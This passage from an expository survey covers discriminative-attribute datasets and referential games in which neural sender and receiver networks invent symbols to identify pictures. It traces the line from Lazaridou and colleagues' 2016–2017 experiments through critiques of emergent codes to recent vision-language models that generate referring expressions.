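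In *Capturing Discriminative Attributes in a Distributional Space*, Krebs and Paperno (2016), who worked at the same centre in Trento, directly tested the 2016 recipe on unrepaired lists. They proposed a version of the task that uses words instead of pictures. They built triples from McRae's lists, such as airplane, helicopter, wings, where the attribute belongs to the first word but not the second. Simply choosing the word whose text vector was closer to the attribute's identified the owner 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Krebs and Paperno planned to have people check the data because of the "inherent noise" in such lists.

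*SemEval-2018 Task 10* (Krebs, Lenci and Paperno, 2018) describes this checking, which was done for a competition. The organisers started from the approach of the 2016 paper. They paired each word with its 100 nearest neighbours in meaning and counted as a difference any visual attribute listed for the first word but not for the second. Two annotators then checked a random sample of these supposed differences. Both accepted 45.2%, both rejected 33%, and they disagreed about 21.8%. The organisers dropped the disputed ones too, so they discarded 54.8% of the sampled differences.

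The rate for DAN's labels is probably much lower. If McRae's lists omit about three quarters of a concept's visual attributes, independently for each word, then about 86% of the shared attributes that appear in at least one list would appear in only one, and so would wrongly look like differences. Omissions aren't independent, but the calculation shows how incomplete lists can produce so many false differences. ViSA has fewer gaps. The competition also compared only related words, which share many attributes, while most of DAN's pairs are unrelated, like a cat and a sofa. And the organisers shortened each attribute to its last word, so that "has wings" became "wings", which must have spoiled some items. In the 2016 data, the labels for pairs of similar things are the most likely to be wrong, and the pilot also went badly on such pairs.

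The competition kept the rule that the attribute must belong to the first word, so "red" counts as a difference for "apple, banana" but not for "banana, apple". The organisers call this choice somewhat arbitrary and expected that accepting both orders would make the task harder. For a speaker, though, the rule is more useful than accepting both orders, because it settles which object the word describes.

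Teams had to decide whether each of 2,340 triples described a real difference. The best of 21 teams reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.607 for the method of choosing the closer word vector. Three trained linguists, voting by majority on 100 triples, reached 0.90. These scores can't be compared with DAN's 0.56, since a yes-or-no question with balanced answers is much easier than finding 20 attributes among 573. The winning team trained on the 2,722 checked triples the organisers meant for tuning rather than the 17,782 unchecked ones, which suggests that the noise in the recipe's output hurt performance.

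Some doubtful cases remained after checking. All of the top five systems failed on 112 triples, and the linguists got only 38% of these right. Some of the official answers were wrong. One was that "peel" distinguishes a banana from an onion, although people peel both. Other questions were unclear, such as whether "acts" distinguishes an actress from an artist.

Later work has used the dataset mostly to compare ways of representing words. *Identifying and Explaining Discriminative Attributes* (2019) presents a system that gives a reason for each answer and scores 0.69, and *Interpretable Syntactic Representations Enable Hierarchical Word Vectors* (2024) uses the triples to test a new kind of word vector. The scores from 2018 are a poor guide to what current language models could do. Suresh and colleagues combined two models, Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o, which closely matched people's unanimous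 judgments, at a level equivalent to accepting about 93% of the true features and 7% of the false ones. A program could query such a model about each word separately and compare the answers, much as DAN compares two attribute scores.

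## From labels to a listener: the referential games

*The red one!* ends with a plan to add a speaker and a listener. Lazaridou and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in August 2016, but they had already posted the first such experiment in May. The experiment is a referential game in which one network (the sender) sees two pictures and sends a symbol, and another (the receiver) has to use the symbol to pick the referent.

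The game also connects the group's work on reference to its earlier work on word vectors. Lazaridou's doctoral thesis, *From predictive to interactive multimodal language learning* (2016), starts with a model that only predicts, moves on to one that learns from recorded interactions between children and their caregivers, and ends with "on-going work" on two agents that learn from each other.

### DAN as a sender

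The sender in the May game is a slightly modified DAN. It has the same three matrices, $\mathbf{M}^a$, $\mathbf{M}^d$ and $\mathbf{M}^D$, in the same order, but 20 hidden units instead of 60. It turns its outputs into probabilities and samples one symbol from them. The symbols are numbers, without names such as has_tail.

The receiver has one matrix of its own, the same shape as $\mathbf{M}^a$, which gives each picture a score for every symbol. When symbol $s$ arrives, the receiver compares the two pictures' scores for $s$ and ignores all the others. If these scores are $b_{r,s}$ for the referent and $b_{c,s}$ for the context object, the usual way of turning them into probabilities gives

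$$P(\text{receiver picks the referent}) = \frac{e^{b_{r,s}}}{e^{b_{r,s}} + e^{b_{c,s}}} = \sigma(b_{r,s} - b_{c,s})$$

Both networks get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the referent and 0 otherwise. They learn through REINFORCE, a standard method for cases where a program finds out only how well its choice turned out. It changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$R \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{choice})$$

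where $R$ is the reward. After a success, both networks become more likely to make the same choices in similar situations. In this plain form a failure changes nothing.

DAN's labels did not record which object had an attribute, but the receiver's choice depends on it. Suppose the cat is the referent and one symbol works like has_cushion, with a score of 3 for the sofa and 0 for the cat. The receiver then picks the cat with probability $\sigma(-3)$, or about 5%. If the symbol instead works like has_tail, with the scores reversed, the probability is about 95%. The game therefore rewards the sender for choosing an attribute that the referent has.

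The sender's calculation is also simpler than DAN's exclusive-or. A symbol is useful to the extent that the referent's score $x$ exceeds the other object's score $y$, and a single linear step can compute $x - y$.

However, the rule depends only on the difference between two scores, so a symbol can work perfectly without standing for any property that an object either has or lacks.

### Two symbols and "cheating"

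Lazaridou and colleagues tried the game on three kinds of scene: photographs of two different things from a list of 100, two objects from the same ReferIt photograph, and drawings of shapes that differed in size, colour and position. Training lasted about 112,000 games. The networks communicated effectively after about 16,000, and then came close to solving the game for all three kinds of scene.

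As a check, the researchers reduced the vocabulary to two symbols. The networks still came close to solving the game, and learned faster. Two symbols cannot describe 100 kinds of object, so the researchers inspected the sender's weights and concluded that it was "in a sense 'cheating'". The sender might, for example, send one symbol if the third number in the image vector was larger for the referent than for the context object, and the other symbol if it was smaller.

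They devised a measure to detect this. If "red" distinguishes X from Y, then X is red, so "red" cannot later distinguish Z from X. A symbol is therefore inconsistent if the sender uses it both when a picture is the referent and when the same picture is the context object. With two symbols, the share of inconsistent symbols was 1.0 in all three settings. With 100 symbols, it was 0 for ReferIt, 0.03 for the photographs of different things and 0.05 for the shapes.

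The measure can mislead in two ways. Inconsistent use can be reasonable. In the paper's example, the Mona Lisa is "the smiling one" next to a frowning face but not next to a broad grin. And with 100 symbols, a picture is less likely to appear in both roles with the same symbol, so even meaningless symbols would look more consistent.

### The 2017 game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, extended the game to 463 concepts with 100 photographs each. They posted the paper in December and presented it in 2017 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The paper cites neither of the earlier 2016 papers, but one of its two senders, the "informed" sender, compares the pictures the way DAN does.

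The informed sender first reduces each image vector to 50 numbers. It then applies 20 filters of size 2×1 to each pair of corresponding numbers, one from the referent and one from the other picture. Each filter is a pair of weights, one for each picture, so the 20 filters form a 2 × 20 matrix, like $\mathbf{M}^d$ in the May game. After a sigmoid, another filter combines the 20 results, as $\mathbf{M}^D$ does. The sender reuses the same filters for all 50 pairs, as DAN reuses its comparison weights.

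The other sender, called "agnostic", joins the two rows of 50 numbers end to end and connects all of them to every symbol. It could in principle learn the same comparison, but its design does not favour doing so.

To find out whether the symbols meant anything, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol that the sender used most often to refer to each one. They compared these groups with 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. Purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. A group containing cows, horses and guns, for example, has a purity of 67% because two of the three are mammals. The table gives results for senders that received the 4,096-number image vectors and could choose from 100 symbols.

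| Sender and game | Symbols used | Games won | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 2 | 99% | 19% |
| Informed | 38 | 100% | 41% |
| Informed, different images | 43 | 100% | 45% |
| Informed, with naming task | 88 | 100% | 70% |

Both senders win nearly every game, so their success rates are weak evidence of how word-like the symbols are. The informed sender's purity is about twice as high, but this is partly because it has more groups, and smaller groups are purer by chance. When the researchers shuffled its symbols at random among the concepts, purity was still about 18%.

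In the different-images game, the sender and the receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the referent was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The researchers hoped that the networks, unable to rely on details of a particular photograph, would move towards general concepts. Purity rose from 41% to 45%, but the level expected by chance rose more, so the margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21. With only 10 symbols available, the margin rose from 17 points to 19. This is weak evidence that the change had the intended effect.

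Adding a naming task made a much larger difference. The sender spent half its time playing the game and half learning to give photographs their usual names, from a list of 100. When the referent's name was on the list, the sender used that name as its symbol in 47% of cases, compared with 1% by chance.

The researchers then trained a sender in the same way on the naming task and on a game with objects from ReferIt. For each of 298 pairs of pictures, they showed ten people the sender's word and had them choose the picture that seemed more related to it. People chose the right picture 68% of the time. Unlike the 2016 pilot, which measured agreement, this test measured how often people chose correctly.

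The sender was also at a disadvantage, because in 92% of the pairs the people who had originally described the referent had used none of the sender's 100 words. All ten people understood when it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight understood when it sent "fence" for a patch of land.

### Agents that succeed on random noise

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general conceptual properties rather than low-level visual ones. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) challenged this in *How agents see things*. They rebuilt the game with the informed sender and ran each version 100 times from different random starting weights, counting a run as successful if the networks won at least 80% of games. When both networks saw the same pictures, 96 runs succeeded, but when they saw different pictures, only 19 did.

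They then gave the trained networks vectors of random numbers instead of photographs. Networks trained on the same pictures won 95% of these games, and those trained on different pictures won 87%. The second group did better on noise than on new photographs in its own game, where it won 83%.

The networks' success on noise shows that their code can work without objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni also took it as a sign that the networks had learned nothing about concepts such as dogs or chairs, which goes a little too far, because the networks might still detect objects when there are some. Suppose both networks had learned the same reliable tail detector. It would also give any two noise vectors different scores, and the networks could agree on which score was higher even though neither vector shows a tail.

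In another test they swapped the referent and the other noise vector, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs. A sender that used only the referent would give both vectors the same symbol in at least 1% of pairs, even if it used all 100 symbols equally often. The sender therefore almost certainly compares the two inputs, as Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude. But people also make a comparison when they call a dog "the black one" beside a white dog, and "black" still has a stable meaning.

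Their measurements of similarity are stronger evidence. In VGG's image vectors, two photographs of the same concept were on average 1.94 standard deviations more alike than a typical pair. After the sender had processed them, the figure was only 0.57. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. A network that had learned to recognise concepts should have moved the avocados closer together. The sender's and receiver's similarity scores for pairs of pictures became almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98, although each set's correlation with the scores from the original vectors was only 0.33.

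The different-images game did somewhat better. Similarity within a concept fell only to 1.07, and similarity within a broad category such as mammals rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.75. So the change may have helped with categories, but it also caused many runs to fail.

This undermines the claim that playing the game is enough to give symbols conceptual meanings. It does not affect the finding that the networks learn to coordinate, or that a sender built like DAN uses far more symbols than an unstructured one. The purity scores are also still valid as measurements, since symbols can match categories to some extent without representing them. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not repeat the naming task or the test with people, where the meanings came from human labels.

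### Keeping the code understandable

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured how far such a code can be from anything people understand. Its games paired each captioned cartoon scene with a similar one. A sender that learned only from rewards won 98% of games with the receiver it had trained with. People who received its messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

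When people played the receiver, an ordinary captioning model, which described the referent without using the other picture, reached 78% accuracy. Further training on the receiver's success lowered this to 62% and led the model to produce strings such as "it is camping camping". Training a model to caption and play at the same time, as in the 2017 naming experiment, gave at most 71%.

The best method left the captioning model unchanged. The model produced 20 captions, and a separate component learned from the rewards which one to send. The method reached 86% accuracy with human listeners.

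Restricting the sender to correct English did not fully prevent private codes. In one version, the sender could only choose among captions that people had written for the referent. It sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the receiver still chose correctly. The two networks had presumably learned to use the sentence to signal some other difference, such as the colour of the hat.

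### Recent work

Researchers still study games in which networks invent their own symbols. Künkele and Dobnik (2025), in *Learning to Refer*, cite the 2017 game and build their scenes according to Dale and Reiter's algorithm. Their receiver must locate the referent in a picture of several simple 3D objects, and they measure how much of the receiver's probability falls on the correct area. With two objects, the best pair of networks reached 96%, compared with 62% when the messages were random. With five objects, the figures were 84% and 50%.

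In the hardest scenes, which had up to ten objects, the referent differed from the others only in colour, so a person would say "the red one". Only two combinations of vocabulary size and message length clearly beat random messages, and the better one reached 68%. The large number of objects may partly explain these poor results. But the sender could evidently distinguish the colours, because when Künkele and Dobnik trained it directly on English descriptions, it got 93% of them entirely right, so the networks' difficulty seems to lie in developing a shared code.

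Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, avoid this problem because they are trained on English text, but their descriptions don't always single out an object. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and prompted several models to describe it so that someone could find it. People found the object from GPT-4o's descriptions 59.8% of the time, and from other people's spoken descriptions 92.2% of the time. When the prompt also called for brevity, GPT-4o's rate fell to 51.7%.

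*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, was accurate in repeated reference games but used far more words than it needed. It settled on short labels such as "tall cylinder" only when prompted to shorten and reuse its expressions.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a smaller model, Molmo-7B, as a speaker, using a listener's success as the signal. They trace their approach to experiments on learning from interaction that began in 2021. A second copy of Molmo served as the listener and pointed to a spot in the picture. The speaker was rewarded if the spot was inside the box around the referent. They used the REINFORCE learning rule, as in May 2016, and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's language.

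For the final test, people listened to descriptions of objects in 800 pictures and clicked on the object they thought was meant. They chose correctly 75.2% of the time with the model's descriptions from before training, 86.0% with its descriptions from after training, and 92.5% with descriptions written by people. Training also lengthened the model's descriptions from an average of 15.4 words to 18.1, while people's averaged 3.4. The reward depended on whether the listener found the object, so the speaker was not penalized for extra words.

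Wright and Suhr also trained speakers with a listener that predicts where a person would look after each word. When they rewarded each word for moving the predicted gaze closer to the referent, descriptions shrank to 4.0 words but the success rate hardly changed, at 75.5%. When they rewarded the whole description if the gaze reached the referent at any point, the success rate rose to 80.0% with 9.5 words, still nearly three times as many as people used.
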